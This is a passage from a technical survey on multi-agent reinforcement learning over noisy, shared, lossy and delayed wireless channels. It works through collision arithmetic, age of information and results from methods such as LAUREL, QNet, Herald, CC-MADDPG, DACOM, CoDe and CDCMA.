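RAVEN's messages need two bits, which a standard code could protect on a noisy channel. Over seven channel uses with a flip probability of 0.2, both bits would arrive intact 83% of the time, as the table for the guided robot shows. This would keep the modularity of separate design and much of the benefit of joint design. However, a standard code would treat every confusion between symbols as equally bad, so a fully joint code could do better by protecting most against the most harmful confusions. Neither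 Tung and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues compared these two approaches.

### What theory can guarantee

The experiments don't guarantee good performance on a new task or at a new noise level. In *PAC Guarantees for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Restricted Communication*, Raveh and Meir (2019) proved what they believe is the first such guarantee for cooperating agents with noisy communication. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Here it means that, with high probability, the agents end up close to the best policy, and the total reward they lose while learning grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

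Their agents all explore copies of the same environment and report what happens to a central learner, which sends back a table of Q-values. The agents do not invent these messages. Noise alters both the rewards sent to the learner and the Q-values it sends back. Agents can also pass their copies of the table to neighbours, over links that add more noise. Each agent then takes a weighted average of the versions it has. For example, if its own copy has a noise variance of 1 and a neighbour's copy arrives with a variance of 2, weighting them two thirds and one third gives an average with a variance of two thirds. Sharing over a noisy link can therefore help, even though every shared copy is noisier than the original.

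The guarantee has separate error terms for limited data, for stopping the learner's calculation early, and for each kind of noise. It requires the noise to average zero and to be independent of the Q-values and of the data collected so far. Bit flips in a learned code do not meet this requirement, because the damage from a flip depends on what the message meant.

*Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) studies agents that learn from reports of their neighbours' actions when each transmitted bit may flip with probability $p$. Each agent sends its action, a 0 or a 1, $K$ times. If the receiver takes a majority vote before learning, enough repetitions remove the noise. If it instead calculates its payoff for every copy and averages the results, repetition removes the randomness but not the bias. However many copies arrive, the difference between the payoffs for 0 and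 1 is multiplied by $1-2p$, which leaves 60% of its true size at $p = 0.2$.

*Reinforcement Learning for Jointly Optimal Coding and Control Policies* (Hubbard, Cregg and Yüksel, 2024) contains the strongest result on learning codes and behaviour together. It proves that, when an encoder sends a controller a limited number of bits per step, a reinforcement-learning algorithm converges to a nearly optimal combination of code and control policy. The channel in the paper has no noise, so the proof does not cover the guided robot, where the code also has to correct errors.

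## Interference: many agents on one channel

Interference, unlike noise, depends on how much the agents transmit. A longer error-correcting code protects a message better against noise but keeps the channel busy for longer, which makes a collision with another agent's message more likely. A protocol that works well for one pair of agents can therefore fail when the whole team uses it.

The simplest model divides time into slots, each long enough for one message. A message gets through only if nobody else sends in the same slot. Suppose each of $n$ agents sends with probability $p$. A particular agent is the only sender with probability $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ agents could be that sender, so the chance that a slot delivers a message is

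$$n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

| Chance that each agent sends | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two agents that each send with probability $p = 1/2$ deliver a message in half the slots, which is the best they can do without coordinating. Ten agents with the same $p$ deliver one in about 1% of slots. If all of them send at every step, as CommNet and TarMAC agents do, nothing gets through. For $n$ agents, the best $p$ is $1/n$, but the success rate still falls towards $1/e$, or about 37%, as $n$ grows.

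Ten agents taking turns could use every slot, and each would send once every ten slots, whereas random sending at $p = 0.1$ gets each agent's message through about once every 26 slots. But taking turns requires a shared clock and an agreed order, and a slot goes unused whenever the agent assigned to it has nothing to report.

### Listening before sending

Wi-Fi reduces collisions by carrier sensing, in which a device listens before transmitting and waits while it hears another transmission. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025) describes the procedure. Once the channel is idle, the device waits for a fixed gap and then for a random back-off time. It draws a random whole number from a range, counts down through idle slots, and transmits at zero. If no acknowledgement arrives, it doubles the range and tries again.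 In the 802.11a standard, the range starts at 0–15 and can grow to 0–1023.

Suppose $n$ devices all have a packet waiting when the channel falls idle. A packet gets through if no other device drew the same number, which happens with probability $(15/16)^{n-1}$ at the starting range of 16 numbers. That is 94% for two devices, 77% for five, 56% for ten and 4% for fifty. At the widest range, fifty devices would each succeed 95% of the time. But a device widens its range only when it detects that a packet failed, and receivers do not acknowledge broadcasts, so agents that broadcast their messages stay at the starting range however large the team is. Collisions are even more likely when the agents act on the same clock, because their messages all become ready at the same moment.

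The back-off time can also depend on a message's importance. If agents with higher SchedNet weights wait less, the agent with the most important message sends first, and the others detect the transmission and wait.

Carrier sensing can still fail because a sender detects transmissions near itself, not near the receiver. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall may be unable to detect each other and so transmit at the same time. A third robot in the gap, within range of both, then receives neither message because the signals overlap.

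Overlapping transmissions do not always destroy each other, however. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Practical Communication Strategies in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a radio channel in which a receiver can decode a packet if

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta' + N} \ge \Theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the packet's signal, $\theta'$ is the strength of any interfering signal, and $N$ is the background noise. In one of their tasks the threshold $\Theta$ is 15 decibels, so the packet has to be about 32 times as strong as everything else combined. If signals weaken with the cube of distance, the interfering robot must be at least three times as far away as the sender. The same collision can therefore destroy a message for one teammate and leave it intact for another.

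### When messages add up

Simões, Lau and Reis (2020), in *Multi Agent Deep Learning with Cooperative Communication*, tested a milder form of interference. With a fixed probability, a receiver gets only the sum or average of simultaneous messages and cannot tell who sent what. Liu and colleagues call this "message jumble". The 2020 paper's method, A3C2, trains senders with gradients from the receivers, as DIAL does.

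Simões and colleagues tested the effect of jumbled messages in four tasks: finding a hidden reward zone, crossing road junctions, hunting prey, and dividing landmarks between two agents. They jumbled messages with probability 0.5 and compared the effect with that of losing half the messages and that of adding Gaussian noise. Losing messages did the most harm. The agents often learned codes that compensated for noise or jumbling, and even with all three faults at once they did better than agents that could not communicate.

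Agents can still communicate over a channel that sums their messages if most of them have nothing to report. If the agent that has found the reward zone sends its position and the others send zeros, the sum is that position. If cars at a junction send 1 for "turning" and 0 for "going straight", the sum is the number of cars turning, though it doesn't show which ones. CommNet averages all its messages by design, so this kind of interference would affect it little.

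Real interference is harder to deal with. A collision between two packets usually leaves nothing to decode, which is closer to the loss that did the most harm. The jumbling probability also stays at 0.5 however often the agents send, so they can't reduce interference by sending less. The bursty-noise model in the previous section has the same limitation. The landmark task hardly tests jumbling because each of its two agents hears only the other. If the sum leaves out the receiver's own message, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the jumbled message is the same as the original.

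### Learning when to transmit

In LAUREL, Hu and colleagues' method, agents can learn to reduce interference by sending less. At each step, an agent chooses a move and whether to send a message. Messages reach teammates one step later, which makes the channel part of the environment, so standard algorithms can train the team without passing gradients through it. Because of this delay, agents act on slightly old information.

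Agents also observe the strength of the signals they receive. Because an agent can get the senders' positions from their messages, it can learn how signals weaken with distance and predict whether its own message would arrive. A signal much weaker than expected suggests an obstacle between the sender and the receiver.

The number of messages that arrive is unpredictable, so LAUREL passes each one through the same small network and adds up the results. This preserves information that a plain average loses. For example, the messages 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2, but if the network squares each number first, the sums are 10 and 8.

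In the main test, three predators search a 10-by-10 grid for a prey. Each predator sees only its own square, and a long obstacle blocks movement and weakens signals. The agents use a form of carrier sensing. Once its countdown has ended, an agent transmits with probability 0.3 if the channel is free. The table compares LAUREL with IC3Net, which learns when to send but does not observe the channel.

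| Average steps to catch the prey | IC3Net | LAUREL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed background noise | 25.6 | 20.5 |
| Noise that varies between episodes | 26.6 | 21.0 |
| Varying noise and obstacle materials | 32.8 | 21.1 |

IC3Net's results varied by eight or nine steps between runs and LAUREL's by less than one, so the evidence that LAUREL is more reliable is stronger than the evidence that it is faster. Part of LAUREL's gain comes from how it combines messages. A version trained with a different algorithm needed 18.7 steps with the squaring-style encoder and 21.2 with a plain average.

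The trained agents sent messages most often in the first few steps, when no agent knew where the others were, and again when one of them caught the prey. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of slots per step, LAUREL agents sent messages less often and did almost as well as before. TarMAC agents, which always send, took many more steps.

In a second game, five lumberjacks had to find trees that each took two of them to chop. LAUREL did much better than silent agents when there were three trees, but only about as well when there were two. TarMAC failed to learn a good policy in either case and did worse than the silent agents. Hu and colleagues conclude that communication can do harm when agents ignore the state of the channel. The collision arithmetic supports this, but TarMAC has also trained poorly over perfect channels, so interference may not be the only cause of its poor results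 here.

*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar games and the same kind of channel. It finds that even three to five agents lose a noticeable share of packets to distance, obstacles and contention. Its method, CLOVER, changes the network that combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team, so that the network takes into account who communicated with whom. The agents still choose only whether to send. They could also adjust their transmission power, but a stronger signal would both reach and interfere with more teammates.

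### Learning the rules of access

Wireless researchers have used reinforcement learning to replace the access rules. In *Towards Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Protocol Synthesis* (Dutta and Biswas, 2021), each device learns how often to transmit. The devices reach the theoretical maximum throughput and keep it when they have more traffic to send, whereas throughput falls under classical random access. For example, when ten agents in the slotted model double their sending probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the success rate falls from 39% to 27%. The designer can also give some devices priority, which would suit a team in which one robot is about to enter a gap.

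Mota, Valcarce and colleagues (2021), in *The Emergence of Wireless MAC Protocols with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had devices learn the signals for arranging access as well. Medium access control (MAC) is the part of a network protocol that controls which device may transmit. Two devices must deliver packets to a base station over a shared channel. At each step, a device can send its oldest packet, delete it, or do nothing. It can also send the base station one of two control symbols, and the base station can reply with one of three. The symbols have no meaning at the start. The team earns 3 points when a new packet arrives, loses 3 when a device deletes a packet that has not arrived, and otherwise loses 1 per step.

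In the standard protocol used for comparison, a device with a packet sends a request, waits for the base station to grant it, transmits, and deletes the packet once the base station acknowledges it. The two devices never collide, but every packet has to wait for a grant.

The learned protocols delivered more packets per step than the standard protocol at every error rate tested, from one packet in ten to one in ten thousand. Their lead was smaller when each device had two packets to send instead of one. Agents that could not exchange control symbols did worst. The best of 32 learned protocols delivered 99.973% of packets, losing about 27 per 100,000, while the standard one delivered 99.998%, losing about 2. The higher throughput may be worth the extra losses for position reports that are soon out of date, but not for a message that a robot sends only once.

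Mota and colleagues assumed that control symbols always arrive intact and never collide, so the devices use a perfect channel to arrange access to an imperfect one. Other systems also depend on extra communication. Pi and colleagues describe a spectrum-sharing experiment in which agents avoided more conflicts when they exchanged rewards, states and actions than when they exchanged rewards alone. On a crowded channel, those exchanges would add to the congestion.

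More recent work uses more realistic simulators and larger models. *Wireless MAC Protocol Synthesis and Optimization with Multi-Agent Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Keshtiarast, Renaldi and Petrova, 2024) trained devices in ns-3, a detailed network simulator, and the protocols they learned outperformed existing ones in a range of scenarios. *LLM4MAC* (2025) uses a language model to develop access protocols for changing networks, and it also beat its baselines in simulation.

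### QNet: deciding whether to use a network it cannot see

Agarwal, Asija and colleagues (2025) tested learned sending decisions on real Wi-Fi radios in *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network*. Each agent tracks something it cannot observe, such as the position of a distant vehicle, and a server has the measurements. Every tenth of a second, the agent decides whether to ask the server for the latest measurement. It does not know how many others share the network or how many packets are waiting. It can judge the state of the network only from the replies it gets, particularly the age of its newest measurement.

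Agents' information gets old if they query too rarely, but queries and replies queue up and arrive late if they query too often. The agent's policy, QNet, has to set the rate in between that gives the smallest squared error in the agent's estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues trained QNet in a very simple simulator that represents the network and the server as a single queue:

1. When the agent queries, a measurement joins the back of the queue.
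2. The packet at the front finishes in each time slot with probability $q$, so it takes $1/q$ slots on average.
3. When a packet finishes, the agent receives the measurement, which is as old as the time the packet spent in the queue.

At $q = 0.05$ a packet takes 20 slots on average, and at $q = 1$ it takes one. If $q = 0.5$ and the agent queries in every slot, the queue grows by one packet every two slots. After 100 slots, a new query has about 50 packets ahead of it and waits about 100 slots. Only this agent's packets enter the queue, so the simulator represents other agents only by lowering $q$.

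QNet has one network that estimates the vehicle's state and two that learn when to query. The estimator trains alone at first, because agents given poor estimates learned either to query almost constantly or to stop querying for long periods. Agarwal and colleagues found that a single model trained on all values of $q$ queried at about the same rate regardless of the state of the communication network, so they trained three models, for $q$ from 0.05 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.3, and from 0.3 to 1. In use, each model estimates the value of querying and of waiting, and the agent takes the action with the highest of the six estimates.

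The Wi-Fi tests used between 5 and 50 radios in a 20-by-20-metre grid, all connected to one access point that also acted as the server. Packet error rates reached 60%, and one-way delays ranged from 10 milliseconds to 2 seconds. QNet had no further training on the real network.

They compared it with three other rules. The first queries at every opportunity, the second when the agent's error exceeds a threshold, and the third with a probability that rises with the error. The last two require the true error, which a real agent would not know. The table gives the average error in metres, and each row uses the best of six thresholds and the best of four probability formulas. The cellular rows come from a separate experiment with two agents.

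| Network | Always query | Best threshold | Best probability | QNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi, 5 agents | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wi-Fi, 25 agents | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wi-Fi, 30 agents | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Wi-Fi, 40 agents | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Wi-Fi, 50 agents | 31.3 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 25.0 |
| Cellular, stationary | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Cellular, moving, short delays | 1.68 | 1.85 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
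| Cellular, moving, long delays | 2.98 | 1.92 | 2.11 | 1.82 |

With five agents the network had spare capacity, and QNet did worse than constant querying because it withheld queries unnecessarily. With 25 agents the two had the same error, but constant querying used about 1.5 times as many queries. With 30 or more agents QNet was clearly better than constant querying. It also matched or nearly matched the best of the threshold rules that used the true error, even though the best threshold changed with the number of agents.

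With 50 agents, every rule failed because declining to query removed only part of the traffic. Each radio sent the server a 1,024-byte sensor message every tenth of a second, and the query was only a mark inside that message, so an agent that declined to query saved the server's reply but not its own transmission. With 40 agents, the sensor messages took up 3.3 megabits per second, and replying to all of them would have brought the total to 6.6, more than the link's 6 megabits per second even before packet overhead. With 50 agents, the sensor messages alone took up 4.1 megabits per second. QNet could not reduce that part of the load, so these tests may understate what an agent could save by learning when to transmit at all.

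Agarwal and colleagues compared simulated and real results at the same average age of information. On Wi-Fi the errors were close, at 1.12 and 1.20 metres for the freshest information and 1.53 and 1.80 for the oldest. On the cellular networks the real errors were 22–29% higher than in simulation. This comparison mainly tests the estimator, because it doesn't measure whether the agents chose the right query rate. The comparison with other rules is better evidence of that.

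The cellular tests used recordings of real 4G connections in New York and Ghent, played back through an emulator. QNet helped when delays were long and made little difference when they were short. Each agent had its own recorded links, which did not change with the traffic the agents sent. These tests therefore show that QNet can avoid overloading a slow link, but the evidence about agents competing for the same channel comes from Wi-Fi.

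### Sharing the channel with other users

Agents with separate rewards have a reason to crowd one another out, unlike agents that share a reward. In the slotted model, suppose nine agents each send with probability 0.1 and a tenth, which had been doing the same, starts sending in every slot. The tenth agent's messages then get through in 39% of slots instead of 3.9%, and the other nine agents' messages never get through. A cooperative team could treat other users of the channel the same way, because its reward does not depend on whether their messages get through.

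Ordinary Wi-Fi devices have little defence against a learned sender that always has a packet ready and transmits as soon as the fixed gap ends. A standard device nearby counts down its random backoff only during idle slots, and the learned sender leaves none, so the standard device never gets a packet through. Even if it draws a backoff of zero, its packet collides with the learned sender's, and it doubles the range for its next draw.

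Research on Wi-Fi access points takes more account of other users. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs*, access points compete for the channel under the ordinary rules to remain compatible with older equipment. Once one has won the channel, they use learning to get more out of simultaneous transmissions. *Learning Multi-Access Point Coordination in Agentic AI Wi-Fi with Large Language Models* (2025) has access points negotiate through language models. They begin by taking turns, and when interference is low they learn to transmit at the same time. The simulations include a network where two of these access points work alongside several conventional ones.

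A designer can also reward fairness directly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Next Generation of Multi-AP Coordinated Spatial Reuse* (2026) uses a measure that favours a high total data rate while preserving fairness across the network. A common measure of this kind adds up the natural logarithms of the users' rates. If two users share 10 megabits per second, the sum is 2.2 when they get 9 and 1, and 3.2 when they get 5 each. A fairness reward works only if training includes the other users and counts their rates.

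Standard protocols also need no training and work between devices from different makers. Learned signals lack both advantages. Pi and colleagues add that people cannot read these signals and that their reliability in network management still needs to be established. On a public Wi-Fi channel, it is therefore safer for agents to learn whether a message is worth sending and leave the timing to the standard rules, as QNet does. A team with a private channel can replace those rules without harming other users, but it should first compare the learned protocol with simply taking turns. When every agent always has something to send, taking turns already fills every slot, so a learned protocol can deliver more only if the agents' needs are uneven or hard to predict.

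## Lost and late messages

Whatever rules agents follow for sharing a channel, some messages will collide and others will have to wait. A receiver that expects a message at every step can notice when one is lost. A late message is harder to spot because it looks like any other but describes an earlier state. For example, a robot that receives "the gap is clear" two seconds late may drive into a teammate.

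When a radio resends a failed packet, the message may arrive late instead of being lost, but if it arrives after the agent has to act, it is effectively lost. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$ and there is time for $k$ attempts, the message misses the deadline with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.6$, about 22% of messages are still undelivered after three attempts. Noise also causes losses, because receivers discard packets that fail the error check.

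### Age of information

The age of information is the time since the sender generated the newest report that the receiver has. If that report dates from time $g(t)$, the age at time $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = t - g(t).$$

Suppose that at each step a robot drives one square towards the gap and reports its position. A report normally takes one step to arrive, but the channel loses report 3, report 4 takes three steps, and report 6 takes two.

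| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that arrives | 1 | 2 | none | none | 5 | 4 |
| Newest report held | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Age of the newest report | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Age of the last report to arrive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The receiver gets no report at steps 4 and 5, and it cannot tell that the first missing report was lost and the second was delayed. At step 7, report 4 arrives after report 5. A receiver that uses whichever report arrived last now places the robot three squares behind its true position instead of two.

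If every report takes $d$ steps to arrive and the channel loses each one independently with probability $p$, the average age of the latest report received is $d + p/(1-p)$. A loss rate of 16% adds only about 0.2 steps to the age, while a rate of 90% adds nine. The harm depends on how fast the reported state changes, since an old report that a robot is waiting remains correct while the robot is still waiting.

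### Repeating and dating messages

Sending every message twice doubles the load on the channel and helps less when losses come in bursts. At a loss rate of 16%, two copies leave 2.6% of messages undelivered if losses are independent, but 8% if the second copy is lost in half the cases where the first is lost.

Repeating messages on a crowded channel can reduce the share that get through. In the slotted model from the previous section, ten agents that each send with probability 0.1 get 39% of their messages through. If all ten send everything twice, each copy arrives only 13% of the time, and at least one of the two arrives 25% of the time. Repetition therefore suits agents that send rarely on a channel with spare capacity. An agent that reports its position at every step gains little from it, because its next report provides newer information anyway.

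Adding a sequence number or time stamp to a message takes only a few bits. A sequence number lets the receiver discard report 4 in the example above. A time stamp also shows how old a report is, if the agents' clocks agree.

### Storing or predicting what is missing

A receiver can also reuse the last message it got, as in temporal message control, which worked well at loss rates up to 16%. At much higher rates the stored copies are often too old. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with StarCraft teams that had trained over a perfect channel. It deleted 90% of the messages on every link and compared several responses, including its own method, Herald.

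| Win rate at 90% loss | Perfect channel | All messages cut | Ignore missing messages | Reuse the last message | Herald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 81.8% | 51.6% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 79.2% |
| 2s3z | 80.8% | 50.6% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 79.3% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 93.0% | 70.9% | 81.4% | 74.0% | 91.6% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 39.3% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 30.1% |
| Corridor | 57.9% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 52.5% |

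On two maps, reusing the last message did clearly worse than ignoring the gap, and it made little difference on the others. On 5m_vs_6m, it did worse than cutting all communication.

Herald instead predicts the missing messages. It runs on the receiving agent and leaves the team's own networks unchanged:

1. A recurrent network tracks each teammate's messages over time, including how long ago the last one arrived.
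2. When a message is missing, Herald predicts the teammate's internal state and last action from this record and from the messages that did arrive.
3. It also estimates how accurate the prediction is, so that the receiver can give a doubtful one less weight.

Training starts with 240 games recorded over a perfect channel. The algorithm deletes messages from these recordings and trains Herald to restore them. Herald then trains on another 240 games in which the team acts on its predictions, because errors in those predictions lead to situations that the first recordings do not contain. Without this second stage, the win rate on Corridor was five percentage points lower.

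Ignoring missing messages can work better than filling the gaps with bad predictions. This was true on every map when Hu and colleagues used a model already in the team's networks, which predicts how an agent's state will develop. Two other learned predictors, MARO and MATCH, did better than that model but worse than Herald. However, both were designed to train together with the team, and Hu and colleagues trained only the predictors.

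On average, Herald kept 92% of the win rate its team had over a perfect channel. Depending on the map, it kept between 75% and 95% of the gain from communication, measured against the same team with all its messages cut. That baseline is weak because the agents had trained to rely on messages. On Corridor, Zuo and colleagues' silent MAPPO team won more often than Herald's team did even over a perfect channel, though after much longer training. Herald works well for a team that depends on its channel, but training a team without messages might make it unnecessary.

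Agents can also store their own plans. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each agent plans several moves ahead and continues with its earlier plan when no messages arrive. Success fell gradually as more steps passed without communication, then dropped markedly when 95% of steps had none.

### Training with missing messages

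The simplest way to prepare a team for losses is to delete messages during training. Kim, Cho and Sung (2019), in *Message-Dropout*, remove each teammate's whole message with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and put zeros in its place. They never remove the agent's own observation. An agent with two teammates therefore trains with both messages, with either one alone, and with neither. After training, the agent scales down the weights on incoming messages by the share that it kept during training, because all of them are now supposed to arrive. (If the real channel loses messages at the training rate, this scaling makes the surviving ones weaker than they were in training.)

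The experiments used six or eight pursuers chasing two targets, with raw observations as messages. Dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best, even over a perfect channel. With eight pursuers, agents that trained on every message did worse than agents that never communicated, apparently because the larger input made learning too difficult. When half of the links broke after training, the dropout agents did better than both other groups. When all the links broke, the agents that had trained without communication did best.

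Real message losses depend on where the agents are, but random deletion treats every link alike. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) therefore gives each link a status $\iota^{ji}$, which is 1 if agent $j$'s message reaches agent $i$ intact and 0 otherwise. A function of the two agents' states, the "prior" in the title, predicts this status. The function can be a hand-written rule, a model learned from data, or random dropout.

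The method then adds two terms to the team's reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\alpha\,\iota^{ji}\, I_{\text{low}}(m^{ji};a^i) - \beta\,(1-\iota^{ji})\, I_{\text{up}}(m^{ji};a^i)\Big].$$

CC-MADDPG adds two terms to the training objective of the actor-critic method MADDPG. The first rewards agents whose actions depend on intact messages, and the second penalises actions that depend on damaged or lost ones. One network learns a lower bound, $I_{\text{low}}$, on the mutual information between message and action, and another learns an upper bound, $I_{\text{up}}$. If the bounds are accurate, raising $I_{\text{low}}$ increases the mutual information for intact messages, and reducing $I_{\text{up}}$ decreases it for damaged or lost ones.

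The paper tests it on two kinds of lossy channel. In the Markov setting, each link moves at random between one intact state and several lossy ones, and loss increases with the number of lossy states. In the distance setting, loss increases as the threshold distance shrinks, and the smallest threshold allows almost no communication. The table shows average rewards in a chase (Simple Tag) and a task with assigned landmarks (Simple Reference), under the heaviest loss of each kind.

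| | Tag: perfect | Tag: Markov | Tag: distance | Reference: perfect | Reference: Markov | Reference: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG with full communication | 75.9 | 54.4 | 1.5 | 51.0 | 27.9 | 4.0 |
| The same with 20% dropout | 70.3 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 54.4 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| MADDPG "without communication" | 5.2 | 6.0 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| CC-MADDPG | 134.7 | 131.4 | 138.0 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 62.1 |

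CC-MADDPG has the highest average score in every column, but the scores vary widely. In the chase over a perfect channel, the standard deviation was 90 for CC-MADDPG and 65 for full communication.

The third row suggests that the advantage has little to do with messages. Agents without communication should score the same on every channel, but their score in the chase rose from 5.2 to 71.2 as the channel got worse. Most likely, the test fed them messages they had never learned to read, and they improved as the channel lost more of these. A team that received no messages would then score about 71, close to the 75.9 for full communication over a perfect channel. CC-MADDPG's 138.0, over a channel that delivered almost nothing, must come mainly from better training. Its score in Simple Reference did fall under heavy distance-based loss, so those agents probably made some use of their messages.

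Adding only the term for intact messages raised the chase score on a perfect channel from 70.3 to 81.3, while adding only the term for lost messages raised it to 120.5. The larger gain is surprising because, in the paper's model, a lost message reaches the receiver as zeros and cannot influence its action. If the two still appear related, something else must link them, such as a situation both agents can see. The lost-message term changed what the agents learned, but the experiments do not show that it worked by making them ignore bad messages.

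### Waiting for late messages

If messages usually arrive within a time step, an agent can wait for them, but it then acts later. In *DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2022), agents learn how long to wait. A neural network called TimeNet sets a timer based on the agent's observation and recent communication delays. When the timer ends, the agent acts on whatever has arrived, together with stored messages from earlier steps. The critic uses both the waiting times and the actions to estimate the return, so its gradient indicates whether TimeNet should set a longer wait.

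An agent should wait another millisecond for a message if the probability that the message arrives in that time, multiplied by what it would add to the return, is greater than the return lost by acting a millisecond later. A car approaching a blind corner should wait longer than one with a clear view, because a message would add more to its return.

Yuan and colleagues tested DACOM in a predator–prey game with average message delays of 10% to 90% of a time step. Agents using DACOM earned more reward than those using other methods at intermediate delays, but they did no better than agents without communication when delays exceeded 70% of a step. Fixed timers that ended the wait for messages after 15% or 35% of a step also prevented the largest losses of reward from long waits. When delays were short, though, the timers cut off useful messages, and agents using one method earned less reward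 with a timer than without. Some of the other methods send messages through a central node, which added to their delays.

### Sending what stays true for longer

Waiting for messages does not help when they take several steps to arrive. If the delay is fixed, a recurrent network can learn to estimate a teammate's current state from its old messages. Liu and colleagues describe one such method. They also describe MAAMIF, which predicts missing states and fits smooth curves through reports that arrive at irregular times. MAAMIF trained stably with up to 30% of the information missing.

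Delay does less harm if the sender chooses information that stays valid for longer. A robot's position is out of date after one step, but its plan to go through a gap may hold for ten. *CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to send their intent as a vector, from which another network must be able to predict the sender's next several actions. A second training term keeps the intent similar from one step to the next. The receiver gives more weight to teammates whose intents match its own, and multiplies each weight by $\gamma_T^{\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the age of the message in steps. With $\gamma_T = 0.9$, a message five steps old keeps 59% of its weight.

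The agents trained without delays and then played StarCraft with message delays of three or five steps, either fixed or varying around that average. With fixed delays, CoDe outperformed the other methods on four of six maps at three steps and on five of six at five steps. On the map where it did best, CoDe won 89% of battles at three steps and 87% at five, while TarMAC won 43% and 33%.

Matching intents mattered more to CoDe's win rate than discounting old messages. In three tests with varying delays, removing intent matching lowered the win rate by 8 to 27 percentage points, and removing the discount lowered it by 4 to 5. When every message is equally old, the discount cannot give fresher ones more weight and only makes the agent rely more on itself. Song and colleagues say this is why CoDe did slightly worse with fixed delays than with varying ones.

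### When a late message is worth using

In April 2026, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, proposed a score for deciding whether a late message is worth having. It combines two comparisons. The communication gain is the difference between the return agent $i$ can expect with access to agent $j$'s messages and with no messages at all:

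$$V^g_{ij} = Q_i^{(+j)} - Q_i^{(0)}.$$

The delay cost measures how far the late message $m^r$ shifts the agent's choice of action from what an up-to-date one, $m^{\text{tar}}$, would have led to:

$$V^c_{ij} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\pi_i(m^{\text{tar}})\,\|\,\tilde\pi_i(m^r)\big),$$

where $\tilde\pi_i$ is a policy that favours the actions the critic values most. The score is $c_{ij} = V^g_{ij} - \lambda V^c_{ij}$, and an agent asks for a message only if it predicts a positive score.

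Suppose a robot would enter the gap with probability 0.5 if it heard nothing, 0.4 after a late message, and 0.1 after a current one. Suppose also that the late message raises its expected return by 0.1. The delay cost is 0.23, so with $\lambda = 1$ the score is 0.1 − 0.23 = −0.13 and the robot does not ask for the message, even though it would have helped. When an agent cannot get a current message, it should ask whenever the gain alone is positive, because the delay cost compares the late message with one that is unavailable. Still, the penalty was useful on one StarCraft map, where a moderate $\lambda$ gave better results than zero or a very large value, perhaps because the learned estimates of gain are least reliable for badly outdated messages.

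Gao and colleagues also prove that the return lost to delay is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\sqrt{\tfrac12\Delta_{\text{info}}(t)}\Big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\Delta_{\text{info}}$ is the same kind of divergence as the delay cost, but for the agent's actual policy. The bound is loose. At the discount factor of 0.96 used in some of the experiments, a constant divergence above 0.0032 makes it larger than the greatest difference that any two policies could have.

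Their algorithm, CDCMA, has three parts:

1. Each agent predicts the score for every teammate from its own observation and the messages it holds, and asks those with positive scores for a message.
2. A teammate that receives a request predicts its own observations for the next five steps and encodes them, along with its history, in the message.
3. When messages arrive, the agent combines them by attention, weighting each one by the score it predicted when it asked.

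The tests used random delays of one to five steps, averaging about 1.6 in the easiest setting and 4.0 in the hardest. The table includes TGCNet, which was designed for channels without delay.

| Task and average delay | CDCMA | CoDe | TGCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (reward), 1.6 steps | −1.70 | −3.11 | −2.08 |
| Navigation (reward), 4.0 steps | −1.89 | −4.42 | −2.56 |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r (wins), 1.6 steps | 88% | 59% | 63% |
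| 1o_2r_vs_4r (wins), 4.0 steps | 63% | 24% | 49% |
| 1o_10b_vs_1r (wins), 1.6 steps | 92% | 33% | 66% |
| 1o_10b_vs_1r (wins), 4.0 steps | 73% | 25% | 45% |

CDCMA had the highest average in all sixteen combinations of task and delay, with four training runs each. In navigation, predicting future observations contributed most. In the predator–prey game, predicting five steps ahead, which matched the longest possible delay, worked better than predicting ten, because errors build up over a long forecast.

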